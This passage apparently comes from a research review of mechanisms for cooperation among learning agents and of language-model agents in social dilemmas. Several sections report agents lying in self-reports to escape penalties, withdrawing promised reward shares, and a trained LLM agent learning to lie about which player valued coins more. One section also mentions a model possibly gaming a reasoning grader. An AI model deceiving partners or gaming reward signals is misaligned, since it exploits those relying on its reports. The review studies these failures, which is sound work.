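A defector that sends no request keeps its 3, and its partner keeps 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. Those benefits are small, however. Two cooperators exchange differences of zero, and a silent agent can still answer requests and collect compensation when others exploit it. With the silent agent's payoff first, the running example becomes:

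| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Silent agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Silent agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In every cell of the payoff table, one of the two agents would gain by switching actions. When both cooperate, the silent agent does better by defecting. Its partner then does better by defecting too, after which the silent agent does better by cooperating and collecting compensation, and the partner then does better by cooperating again. Memoryless learners would therefore tend to cycle. At the centre of the cycle, the silent agent cooperates a third of the time and its partner two thirds. The silent agent's payoff from the game itself is then 2, the same as under mutual cooperation, while its partner's is only 1.

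A missing reply is less of a problem. With two agents, it lets the defector keep 3, but the exploited partner loses its compensation, so it has no reason to stay silent. In a group, any other neighbour's reply can still penalize the defector. Because DRIVE uses the lowest reply instead of an average, the penalty doesn't shrink as the group grows. Altmann and colleagues show that every defector that sends requests faces a penalty if it has at least one honest neighbour.

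False reports are harder to contain. An exploiter that reports a reward of 0 instead of 3 gets a reply of 0 and escapes the penalty. A neighbour can also lie in its reply. If it answers a fellow cooperator with −3 instead of 0, the cooperator's modified reward falls from 2 to −1 and the liar's rises from 2 to 5. Because DRIVE uses the lowest reply an agent receives, a single liar can punish a cooperator, just as a single honest neighbour can punish a defector. DRIVE sets no limit on the size of the lie, whereas a false reply in MATE can deduct at most one token.

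An agent that never sends requests and lies in its replies could exploit its partner indefinitely. Suppose it always defects, and replies with −2 whenever its partner defects and sends a request. The partner gets 0 for cooperating and 1 − 2 = −1 for defecting, so it learns to keep cooperating while the other agent earns 3. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies are a weakness of DRIVE and that no scheme based on self-reports can punish an agent that always defects and never sends requests. If no agent follows the protocol, the agents learn only from the game's payoffs.

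In 2024, Phan and colleagues tested what happens when one agent departs from MATE by leaving the exchange completely, by no longer sending tokens, or by sending tokens but ignoring the replies. In the four-agent Coin Game, all three departures reduced cooperation, and leaving completely reduced it most, though the group still did better than plain learners. In Harvest with twelve agents, where agents exchange tokens only with those they can see, none of the departures made a noticeable difference. Lost messages also did more harm in the Coin Game, where performance fell once 10% of messages failed, while Harvest agents tolerated failure rates of up to 40%.

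These results are for the whole group, so they don't show whether the agent that broke the rules gained from it. The rule-breaking was also fixed in advance, and an agent that could learn when to stay silent or lie would be a harder test.

### Cooperation without reports

The self-referenced agents of Mohamed and colleagues don't use one another's rewards, so false reports of those rewards can't mislead them. The version described earlier failed when agents saw only part of the map. Another version leaves the agent's reward unchanged and gives more weight to actions that were followed by good outcomes for others. In Cleanup, its agents collected as much with a partial view as with a full one. However, agents still need access to one another's observations during training, and an outside agent could withhold or falsify them.

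Honest information doesn't always help learners, either. In *Sharing is caring* (2026), agents in a simulated supply chain shared data truthfully, falsely, in a mixture of the two, or not at all. In a high-demand setting where agents lost reward for one another's stock shortages as well as their own, truthful sharing gave the lowest overall score. The retailer scored −440 with truthful sharing, −407 with false sharing, −391 without communication and −363 with the mixture. Truthful sharing also did worst when agents lost reward only for their own shortages. These agents exchanged supply-chain data rather than claims for compensation, so the result doesn't mean that DRIVE would work better with lies.

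*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* also needs no reports from agents, because it bases reward on the state of the shared environment. It scores each run on how much the agents ate, how many apples remained, how unequal consumption was and how long agents went without food, compared with a run without disruption. A low score on any one measure sharply lowers the total. The drop in collapses mentioned earlier occurred when agents learned from a mixture of their own reward and the reward inferred from these scores.

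### What makes an agent accept a penalty?

Even when reports are honest, DRIVE's penalty works only if the agent subtracts it from its own learning signal. The exploiter in the running example still gets 3 from the game, so if it ignores the reply of −3, it keeps learning to defect. An agent can ignore MATE's tokens and guilt in the same way. A fine in Harvest is different because the game itself deducts it from the target's reward.

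A designer who controls every agent can build the subtraction into all of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested developers build the agents independently. Such a developer would have little reason to keep a rule that reduces its agent's 3 to a 0. For the penalty to affect that agent, the exchange would have to take away something the agent already values even if it doesn't follow the protocol.

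## Can agents be held to sharing their rewards?

Reward sharing moves the reward itself, which leaves an agent no penalty to ignore as long as something compels the transfer. If each of n agents keeps a fraction s and splits the rest equally among the others, agent i ends up with

srᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define the self-interest level of a game as the largest s at which everyone prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. The higher this level, the less agents have to share.

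In the running example, an agent bears a fraction s of the 1 it loses by cooperating and receives 1 − s of the 2 its partner gains. The net change is

2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s,

which is positive when s is below 2/3. The self-interest level is therefore 2/3, and each agent has to pass on at least a third of its reward.

The formula doesn't depend on the partner's behaviour, so unlike guilt, enough sharing makes cooperation the better choice from any starting point. The required level of sharing also stays at 2/3 if all payoffs grow tenfold, so sharing avoids the problem fixed tokens have when payoffs change.

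### Binding and revocable sharing

Suppose s is 0.6. If both agents share, each gains 0.2 by cooperating, so both cooperate and earn 2. If only one shares, it receives nothing from its partner's earnings, and cooperating costs it 0.6. The partner would get 0.4 of the 2 that its cooperation brings the sharer, which is less than the 1 it would give up. Both therefore defect, and the sharer passes on 0.4 of its reward of 1. One agent's payoffs are these:

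| | Partner shares | Partner doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 0.6 |
| Don't share | 1.4 | 1 |

If agents choose whether to share their rewards before play and can't change their decision later, they face a coordination problem like the Stag Hunt. Sharing is better if the partner shares more than 40% of the time.

A larger share can remove even this difficulty. If a lone sharer keeps only 0.4 of its reward, its partner gains an extra 1.2 in shared reward by cooperating, more than the 1 it gives up. The partner therefore cooperates while the sharer defects, and the sharer ends up with 1.2 and the partner with 1.8. An agent then does better by sharing, because it earns 1.2 instead of 1 if its partner doesn't share, and 2 instead of 1.8 if its partner does.

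If agents can withdraw, however, an independent learner will learn to stop sharing, because what it receives doesn't immediately depend on what it gives. Suppose both agents keep 0.6 of their reward and cooperate, and then one stops sharing. It keeps its whole 2 and still receives 0.8 from its partner, so its payoff rises at once from 2 to 2.8, while the partner's falls to 1.2. The partner no longer has a reason to cooperate but needs time to learn this. If it starts out cooperating 99% of the time and learns with a step size of 0.1, its cooperation takes about 900 updates to fall to 50%. Until then, the agent that withdrew earns more than the 2 it had before.

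### How group size changes the required share

Suppose each cooperative move still costs an agent 1 and brings the others a total of 2, now split equally among them. By the formula of Willis and colleagues, the self-interest level is then 2/(n + 1):

| Agents | Largest fraction an agent can keep | Fraction it must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
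| 10 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

An agent in a large group holds only a small stake in each agent it helps, but targeted transfers can avoid this. If agents form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, each agent can pass a third of its reward to the neighbour that helps it. The share each agent keeps then stays at 2/3 however large the ring. If agents affect everyone but their close neighbours most, transfers to the two nearest are enough, and the share kept never falls below 1/3. Willis and colleagues calculate the best transfers with a linear program, but the computing time roughly triples with each added player and reached 86 seconds with 17 players.

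Group size also affects whether an agent gains by staying out. The figures here apply the formula to ten agents, nine of which share. If the nine keep 0.18 each, one refusal makes them all defect, and the agent that refused gets 1.82 instead of 2. If they pool their rewards equally, they keep cooperating without that agent, and it gets 4.6. Sharing more than necessary therefore makes cooperation more robust but also lets an agent gain by staying out.

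Requiring everyone to accept before the agreement takes effect would solve this, because an agent that refused would then get 1. With two agents, the same rule protects a lone sharer, which would get 1 instead of 0.6.

Agreeing is still not always rational in other games. Willis and colleagues give the example of Chicken, where a player that expects its partner to cooperate anyway can earn 4 by defecting but only 3 under the agreement.

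### Measuring the level in Harvest and Cleanup

In games with many steps, researchers have to estimate the self-interest level by training agents. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* starts with selfish PPO agents. The experimenters add players one at a time until the group is full, then introduce sharing and lower s in stages, with 9,000 episodes of training at each stage. They do this five times and choose the largest s at which the group's return is not significantly worse than the best average.

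Selfish agents are a deliberately hard starting point. If they learn to cooperate anyway, mutual defection has probably lost its basin of attraction.

In Harvest without sharing, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five runs. With five to seven agents, the group's return collapsed. The next table shows the results after seven agents began to share.

| Fraction kept | Group return, Harvest | Group return, Cleanup |
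|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep and still cooperate is estimated at between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. In the running example with seven agents, it is 0.25. Equal pooling would leave each agent with 0.14 of its own reward, so agents can keep about twice that, but they have to give away roughly 70% or more.

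Before they shared rewards, three agents in a recorded Cleanup run cleaned the river at the start of each episode, left when apples appeared and came back only when the apples stopped growing. After sharing, one of them cleaned full-time, ate no apples and got all its reward from the others' harvest.

Lower values of s always came after more training, which could account for part of the improvement. A second experiment makes this less likely. It used a fixed s to train agents that had never met others. These agents cooperated when s was at the estimated level, but not when they shared nothing. They also cooperated, though more slowly, when they kept slightly more of their rewards than the estimated level. Preventing selfish behaviour may therefore take less sharing than reversing it.

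Sharing rewards didn't help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, where some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and others reward the whole group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everyone. PPO agents didn't learn to do this unless the experimenters added players gradually. Sharing can't correct this failure because it comes from the delay in the benefit, not from a conflict of interest.

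The experimenters set the fraction in all these studies, so the results show how much sharing is enough, but not whether agents would agree to it or keep to it.

### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents decide whether to share their rewards. One agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the contract changes their rewards for the rest of the episode, but they can still take any action.

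Their example contract requires a defector to transfer 1.5 in reward to the other player. In the running example, both players still get 2 if they cooperate. They still get 1 if they both defect, because the two transfers cancel out. If only one cooperates, both get 1.5. Cooperating is therefore better by 0.5 whatever the partner does, and both players prefer this game to the one without a contract.

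Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with contracts of this kind, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the best total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own policy at any point in the game. The proof requires a wide enough choice of contracts and a game that agents can observe fully. The contract must also depend on everyone's actions, or on states that reveal who deviated.

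The proof allows only one agent to make proposals, and that agent takes the whole gain. In the running example, it could charge its partner a signing fee of just under 1. The partner would end up with barely more than the 1 it gets without a contract, and the proposer with almost 3. If several agents can make proposals, one may choose a contract that improves what it would get if the next negotiation failed, and the group's total reward can end up below the maximum.

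Agents are not guaranteed to accept a contract either. *CoopEval* notes that its contract rules still allow an equilibrium in which everyone rejects the contract and defects. When a contract needs unanimous consent, an agent that expects another to refuse gains nothing by voting yes.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight PPO agents, with five runs each. Ordinary training under contracts worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did badly in Cleanup with four or eight agents, because the agents had to judge contracts before they knew how to play under them. MOCA therefore trains agents to play under randomly chosen contracts first, then holds that play fixed while training them to propose and vote on contracts.

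With MOCA, groups reached the best total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma at all three group sizes. In Cleanup, they did at least as well as a single controller that chose every agent's actions. The exception among the larger games was Harvest with two agents, where selfish agents did best because the map was big enough for them to stay out of each other's way.

Agents that could give gifts of the same maximum size did much worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup. This supports the view that commitment matters, but the contracts also had the advantage that their designers had already specified which behaviour to reward, such as removing waste or leaving isolated apples alone. Gifting agents had to discover this themselves.

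The experiments also tested unanimity only loosely. To make learning easier, MOCA counted the votes of only two agents besides the proposer, even in groups of eight. The results are group totals, so they don't show whether proposers took most of the gain, as the theory predicts.

### Learning how much to share

In *D3C* (2020), each agent learns a set of weights that divide its reward between itself and the others, without a contract or a vote. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward. It changes the weights slightly at random, commits to them for a short trial and moves away from the change if its results got worse. This rule is derived from an upper bound on the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total loss in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total loss.

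Over ten runs in the Coin Game, D3C agents came close to the returns of agents trained on the group's total reward, but their cooperation came and went. In one run, both agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while as their reward-sharing weights shifted towards selfishness, and then cooperated again. Similar swings occurred under various training settings. This may be because each trial lasted only five to ten training steps, so an agent could withdraw its share long before its partner adapted, but no experiment compared these trials with longer commitments.

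In five-agent Cleanup, agents using D3C earned higher returns than selfish agents, both as a group and individually. They took turns cleaning, and all of them earned something. When agents were trained on the group's total reward instead, two of them always ended up cleaning for no reward of their own.

Some of D3C's other successes come from games where payoffs are losses, such as commuting times. Sharing is much more attractive in these games because an agent gains immediately by passing on part of its loss. If 3 is subtracted from every payoff in the running example, an agent that keeps 0.6 of its payoff while its partner shares nothing gets −1.2 instead of −2, and the partner gets −2.8. Sharing is now the better choice whatever the partner does, although the self-interest level is still 2/3. *D3C* acknowledges that such an agent is in effect taking reward from others, who have no way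 to refuse.

The same study proves that D3C agents do better than partners that always defect in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent decides separately how to treat every other agent. This lets D3C agents cooperate among themselves and defect against the rest. In Cleanup, they cannot keep the benefits of cooperation from defectors, because a clean river grows apples for everyone.

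### What an enforcer has to do

The three approaches rely on different assumptions:

| | Fixed sharing | Formal contracts | D3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of commitment | Whole game | Whole episode | One short trial |
| What others must observe | Rewards | Actions, or states that reveal them | Rewards |
| Can an agent refuse? | Yes in theory, no in the experiments | Yes | It can keep its own reward but can't refuse transfers |

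All three also need a common currency, so that a unit of reward is worth about the same to the agent that gives it up and the one that receives it. *CoopEval* gives the counterexample of an item its owner is emotionally attached to. Even with a common currency, agents may disagree about what is fair. In an example by Willis and colleagues, mutual cooperation gives one player 9 and the other 3. Each has to give half its reward to the other, so both end up with 6, and the first player could reasonably object.

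The experiments assume that contracts are enforced. Christoffersen and colleagues write the transfers into the reward function, so an agent can't break a contract. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), one learner can receive a fraction of another's reward in return for advice, and the paper calls enforcement "a modeling abstraction". For enforcement outside a simulation, Willis and colleagues suggest courts, smart contracts that execute automatically, or agents that submit programs for one another to inspect.

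Executing agreements automatically doesn't settle every case. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), an agent that can't make a promised transfer immediately gets a score of 0. In one version of the game, the agreement is an ordinary conversation, so the transfer depends on a judgement about whether it covers a particular move.

Binding commitments keep sharing from fading the way gifts do, because a learner can't unlearn a transfer it doesn't control. But agents still have an incentive to withdraw, and the enforcer now has to stop them. With s at 0.6, an agent that defects against a cooperator and reports its reward honestly keeps 1.8, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. If it can hide the reward, it keeps all 3, so defecting again yields more than cooperating, as in the original dilemma.

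An enforcer that misses some violations has to punish the ones it catches more heavily. An agent that withdraws a share gains 0.8 per round while its partner still cooperates. If the enforcer catches this in only one round in ten, the penalty has to be more than 8, which is what an agent earns in four rounds of mutual cooperation. Monitoring also uses resources, and if the agents themselves have to supply them, the second-order free-rider problem returns.

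## Do language-model agents show the same pattern?

Before they play these games, language models have been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including accounts of the games. An experimenter describes the rules in a prompt, the model replies with a move, and the next prompt adds the results.

In most of these experiments, the model's weights stay fixed and only the text in the prompt changes from round to round. Cooperation can still fall, but gradient updates aren't the cause. Only studies that keep training the models on the results of play can show the drift to defection described so far.

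### Reasoning models and sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds, using models available between January and March 2025. In each round, an agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't, then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions grew by 60% and were shared equally within the group. With all seven agents in one group, an agent lost about 0.77 tokens for each one it contributed. Members of the sanctioning group had 20 more tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

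| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Contributions over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | Rose or stayed high |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | Rose or stayed high |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | Rose or stayed high |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | Rose or stayed high |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | Swung up and down |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | Flat |
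| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | Flat |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | Swung up and down |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | Fell to zero |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, contributed less than the others. Cooperation clearly collapsed only among the o1-mini agents, which left the sanctioning group and stopped contributing. One agent's stated reason was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

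Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people in the experiment that inspired this one did the opposite. A reward here is like a zero-sum gift, which learning agents soon stop giving, but the Llama agents apparently continued. Their contributions alone would have earned them about 51 tokens per round, but they earned about 47. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each punishment destroys four, so the gap implies about one punishment per agent per round. Given the reported ratio of punishments to rewards, each agent must also have given away about 17 tokens in rewards.

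An agent that stopped rewarding others would have kept those 17 tokens, and the others would have struggled to retaliate because the experimenters shuffled the agents' names every round. An independent learner would therefore have a strong incentive to stop. The Llama agents' weights never changed, so their generosity doesn't show that agents would keep rewarding each other during training.

The gap between reasoning models and others may not hold for newer models. In 2026, *CoopEval* tested six models, among them Gemini 3 models, on four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the running example's payoffs. In single rounds, all six always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The format may also explain this result, since a single round gives an agent less reason to cooperate than 15 rounds with sanctions.

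Contracts and mediators brought the most cooperation in that benchmark. A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when agents' partners changed. Cooperation under the mechanisms rose when the researchers simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common. These results fit the earlier finding that binding transfers hold up better than voluntary ones.

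### Punishment that lowers contributions

The option to punish raised people's contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but two studies from 2026 found that it lowered language models' contributions. The models played in groups of four for ten rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, and a punisher gave up 1 token to take 3 from its target.

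*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models with downloadable weights. Without punishment, people usually start by contributing about half of what they have and end at about 15%. Of the eleven models with complete results, only Qwen3-32B lowered its contributions, from 15% to zero. Contributions rose in seven models and didn't change in three.

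With punishment available, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 percentage points. They fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished. Several models already contributed almost everything without punishment, so punishment could do little to raise their contributions.

That explanation doesn't apply to the models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Six sizes of Qwen 2.5 ended the game contributing 8 to 16 tokens without punishment, and all six contributed 0.25 to 2.3 tokens less with it. In three of the six, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which gave them another reason to contribute less. Only the largest model punished low contributors more. Teo found almost no link between being punished in one round and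 punishing in the next, so retaliation probably doesn't explain the pattern. The program that read the models' answers counted unreadable ones as zero punishment, so the true amounts of punishment may be higher.

Small changes to a prompt can affect cooperation as much as the option to punish does. In Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. The second result supports the link between reasoning and defection, since the model's weights were the same in both conditions. But it means that a model's cooperation rate under one prompt poorly predicts its behaviour under another.

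The amount of history in the prompt can matter too. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that models cooperate less when they see more past rounds. It tested histories of 0 to 80 rounds in games that included the running example with every payoff multiplied by 100.

### Cooperation across generations

A population of language models can change even if the individual models stay the same. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents played a donor game for 12 rounds. In each round, a donor chose how much of its resources to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but each donor saw how much the recipient had given when it was last a donor, and how much that earlier partner had given before that.

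The six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This process ran for ten generations. Selection worked somewhat like learning, because strategies that earned more were more likely to shape later ones.

Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times. Average resources rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five runs for GPT-4o. In several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs, average resources rose at first and then crashed, which is a collapse as defined here.

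Whether cooperation grew among Claude agents depended on how generous the first generation was. In the three runs where it grew, first-generation donors gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average. In the two where it didn't, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs to start above some threshold, much like learners in a Stag Hunt. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern is consistent with a basin of attraction.

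They also tested a version in which a donor could give up some of its resources to remove twice as much from its partner. With this option, Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up with substantially fewer resources. Claude's agents ended up with more, though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Punishment this rare can hardly have deterred anyone directly. The prompt's warning that others might punish may have changed how much agents gave, or the increase may be due to chance, since Claude's runs varied widely.

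In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied agents sharing a fishery for up to 50 rounds. Agents could punish one another by giving up some of their own payoff, see how well others had done, and vote on a common rule. The prompts didn't state the payoffs, so agents had to infer them from results. Each condition had ten runs.

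With fast-growing fish stocks, groups using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30 rounds. Reasoning therefore doesn't always undermine cooperation. However, a short run doesn't necessarily mean the agents overfished, because a run also ended if any agent starved, and some groups of smaller models failed because they fished too little.

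Removing both the vote and the information about others' success shortened survival to 16 rounds, compared with an average of 21 across all conditions. Groups that started with selfish instructions and had only the vote lasted 38 rounds. Gupta and colleagues removed punishment only in groups of ten simple rule-based agents, where cooperation faded after punishment stopped in round 15. Their results therefore don't show how much punishment contributed to the language models' survival.

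### Measuring fairness and trust

Researchers have also fitted models of fairness to what language models do. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents bid for a shared resource or choose how much to produce for a market. They describe agent i's behaviour as maximizing

πᵢ + θ Σ π̂ⱼ − (γ/2) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where πᵢ is its own payoff, π̂ⱼ its estimate of another agent's payoff and xᵢ its bid or output. The weight θ stands for trust, and γ penalizes differences between the agents' actions.

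Unlike the fixed weights of the inequity-averse learners, θ and γ change during play. When a partner took more than its cooperative share, θ immediately dropped almost to zero and γ rose. In the fitted rule, θ also shrinks as the last round approaches. This resembles answering defection with defection more than it resembles guilt, since the penalty depends on unequal actions, not unequal payoffs. The prompt for cooperative play also told agents to match low bids and punish exploitation, so the fitted trust may partly reflect those instructions.

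*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies Fehr and Schmidt's original formula to models playing an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. It estimates guilt from the offers the models make and envy from the offers they reject. It reports typical guilt weights of 0.2 to 0.3 for people. These are below the 1/3 needed to make mutual cooperation stable in the running example, so a model with human-like guilt would still gain by defecting there.

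But rejections may not measure envy. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected an offer received a guaranteed 40 points. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason then rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-8B accepted even 10 points. If we fitted an envy weight to such a model, we would be mistaking a habit for a preference about payoffs.

### When training continues

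Language models also drift towards defection when they are trained on their own rewards. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by policy gradient, with each agent playing against a copy of itself. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started with rewards above the mutual-defection level and declined towards it. In two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly learned to do better than greedy agents and then collapsed, while Llama and Gemma went straight to greedy play. Prior training on human writing made the models more cooperative at the start of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments but didn't prevent the decline.

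The same study tested altered rewards in Trust-and-Split, one of the bargaining games. Two agents divide coins that are worth ten times more to one of them. Neither knows which one, so they exchange messages first. Agents trained on the pair's total reward learned to give the coins to whoever valued them more. The table shows average rewards per round for Qwen-2.5-7B agents over eight runs. Advantage Alignment is the method described earlier that uses both agents' advantages.

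| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward, own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total reward, total reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Total reward, own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Pooling the reward solved the dilemma only when both agents used it. An agent trained on the total reward earned less against a greedy agent than a greedy agent would have. Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation but was far harder to exploit, though two of its eight runs still ended in greedy play.

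The researchers also trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, learned to lie about which player valued the coins more and took a growing share. A new agent learned to cooperate when its opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent.

Other work adds a moral reward that doesn't come from another agent. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trains Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with PPO in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each action gets a moral score, and half of that score is added to the game's payoff. Some conditions also add half of a score that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the model's reasoning. In a single round of the running example, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting, so it would need to score more than 2 points higher to make up the difference. A model might raise its reasoning score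 by writing better justifications, although the scoring penalizes attempts to game it and checks that the reasoning supports the action.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead trains GPT-4o to copy choices calculated from a selfish or a moral utility function. Because this training happens before play, it can give the model a preference but can't show whether that preference would survive further training on the game's payoffs. None of these training experiments let agents give each other rewards or fines, so whether a language model would learn to stop giving them remains untested.

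Cooperation can also change when the training has nothing to do with these games. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents on tasks such as research and programming. All the agents shared one set of weights and one reward. In tests on collective-action problems, how much the model cooperated varied with the incentives and enforcement, and the training did not make it uniformly more cooperative. Rewarding agents as a team, so that none can gain at the team's expense, therefore doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate in other settings.

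## Why do studies disagree about how well the schemes work?

Inequity aversion helped groups of five agents cooperate in the 2018 study that brought it to these games, and then did badly as a comparison method in several later ones. LIO has a similar record. The studies used different games, learning algorithms and settings, and they measured success in different ways:

| Study | Games and number of agents | Learning algorithm | Sanctions | How researchers chose the settings |
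|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, 2018 | Cleanup and Harvest, 5 | A3C | Fines of 50 | Swept inequity weights, best results at 5 (envy) and 0.05 (guilt) |
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | Cleanup, 2 | Actor-critic | None | Fixed inequity weights at 0 and 0.05, tuned learning rates |
| Dong and colleagues, 2021 | Cleanup, 3, 5 and 10; Harvest, 10 | Q-learning, original code for LIO and inequity aversion | Fining beam off for the new method | Took settings tuned on open-source versions of the games |
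| Kong and colleagues, 2024 | Cleanup, 4 and 8; three other grid games | Actor-critic | None in Cleanup | Set LIO's payment scale by hand |
| Altmann and colleagues, 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma, 2; Coin Game, 2 and 4; Harvest, 12 | Policy gradient | Tagging in Harvest, no fines | Copied inequity weights of 5 and 0.05 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | Coin Game, 2; three other grid games, 4 to 12 | Actor-critic | Fines that cost the punisher as much as the target | Set the fine for each game to cancel the gain from defecting |
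| Mohamed and colleagues, 2026 | Cleanup, 3 to 7; Harvest, 7 and 9; Escape Room, 5 and 10 | PPO | Fines of 50 in Harvest | Tuned inequity weights on separate runs |

### Weights copied from one game to another

Altmann and colleagues reused the weights of 5 and 0.05 but changed both the game and how the weights were assigned. Hughes and colleagues had tested envy and guilt in separate groups, whereas the 2026 study gave every agent both weights, even in the games without fines.

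*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) shows that a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has an equilibrium with partial cooperation when the guilt weight exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), which is also the threshold for stable mutual cooperation. This threshold is 1/3 for the payoffs that Altmann and colleagues used and 1/7 for the milder payoffs that Kong and colleagues used, so a weight that is too low in the first game can be high enough in the second.

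A guilt weight of 0.05 is too low to make cooperating pay in a single round of either game, but smoothing can make up for that. With the smoothing that Demir and colleagues used and no envy, cooperating in the running example would pay once the partner cooperated more than 73% of the time. With the same smoothing and an envy weight of 5, the partner would have to cooperate more than 99% of the time, so most of the harm in this game comes from the envy weight.

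Altmann and colleagues criticize other studies for using a reward of 1 "without further analysis or questioning", but the same objection applies to their own inequity weights.

Yang and colleagues chose their settings for Cleanup more carefully. They set envy to zero, in line with the 2018 finding that only guilt helps there, and tuned learning rates and exploration for inequity aversion as they did for LIO. But they left the guilt weight at 0.05 with slow smoothing (λ = 0.95). With these settings, an agent that stays ahead of its partner eventually loses up to 0.84 in guilt for each apple it eats, leaving a net reward of 0.16. In a group of five, an agent that is ahead of only two others loses half as much. A weight that suits five agents may therefore be too strong for two.

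Tuning explains much of the disagreement. Inequity aversion beat plain learners when Hughes, Mohamed, Demir and their respective colleagues tuned it, in games that included five-agent Cleanup and the ordinary Coin Game. It failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game when its weights were copied rather than tuned. The seven-agent Harvest of Mohamed and colleagues is an exception, because inequity aversion failed there even after tuning.

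### Different games under one name

In Hughes and colleagues' version of Cleanup, agents see a 15-by-15 window of a larger map. Yang and colleagues used fully visible maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells. They also made every agent face upwards, so it had to walk to the river to clean. Kong and colleagues removed the cleaning beam and made agents step onto the waste. Both groups say their changes make the dilemma harder, and in one respect they do, because a cleaner has to leave the apples. But a small, fully visible map probably makes it easier to learn that cleaning produces apples. That may be one reason why *D3C* (2020) found that ordinary actor-critic agents did well on the small map without payments.

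Map changes also complicate the evidence on group size. Dong and colleagues found in 2021 that LIO learned Cleanup with three agents but did worse with five and ten. These were their settings:

| | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 10 × 10 | 25 × 18 | 48 × 18 |
| Steps per episode | 50 | 100 | 100 |
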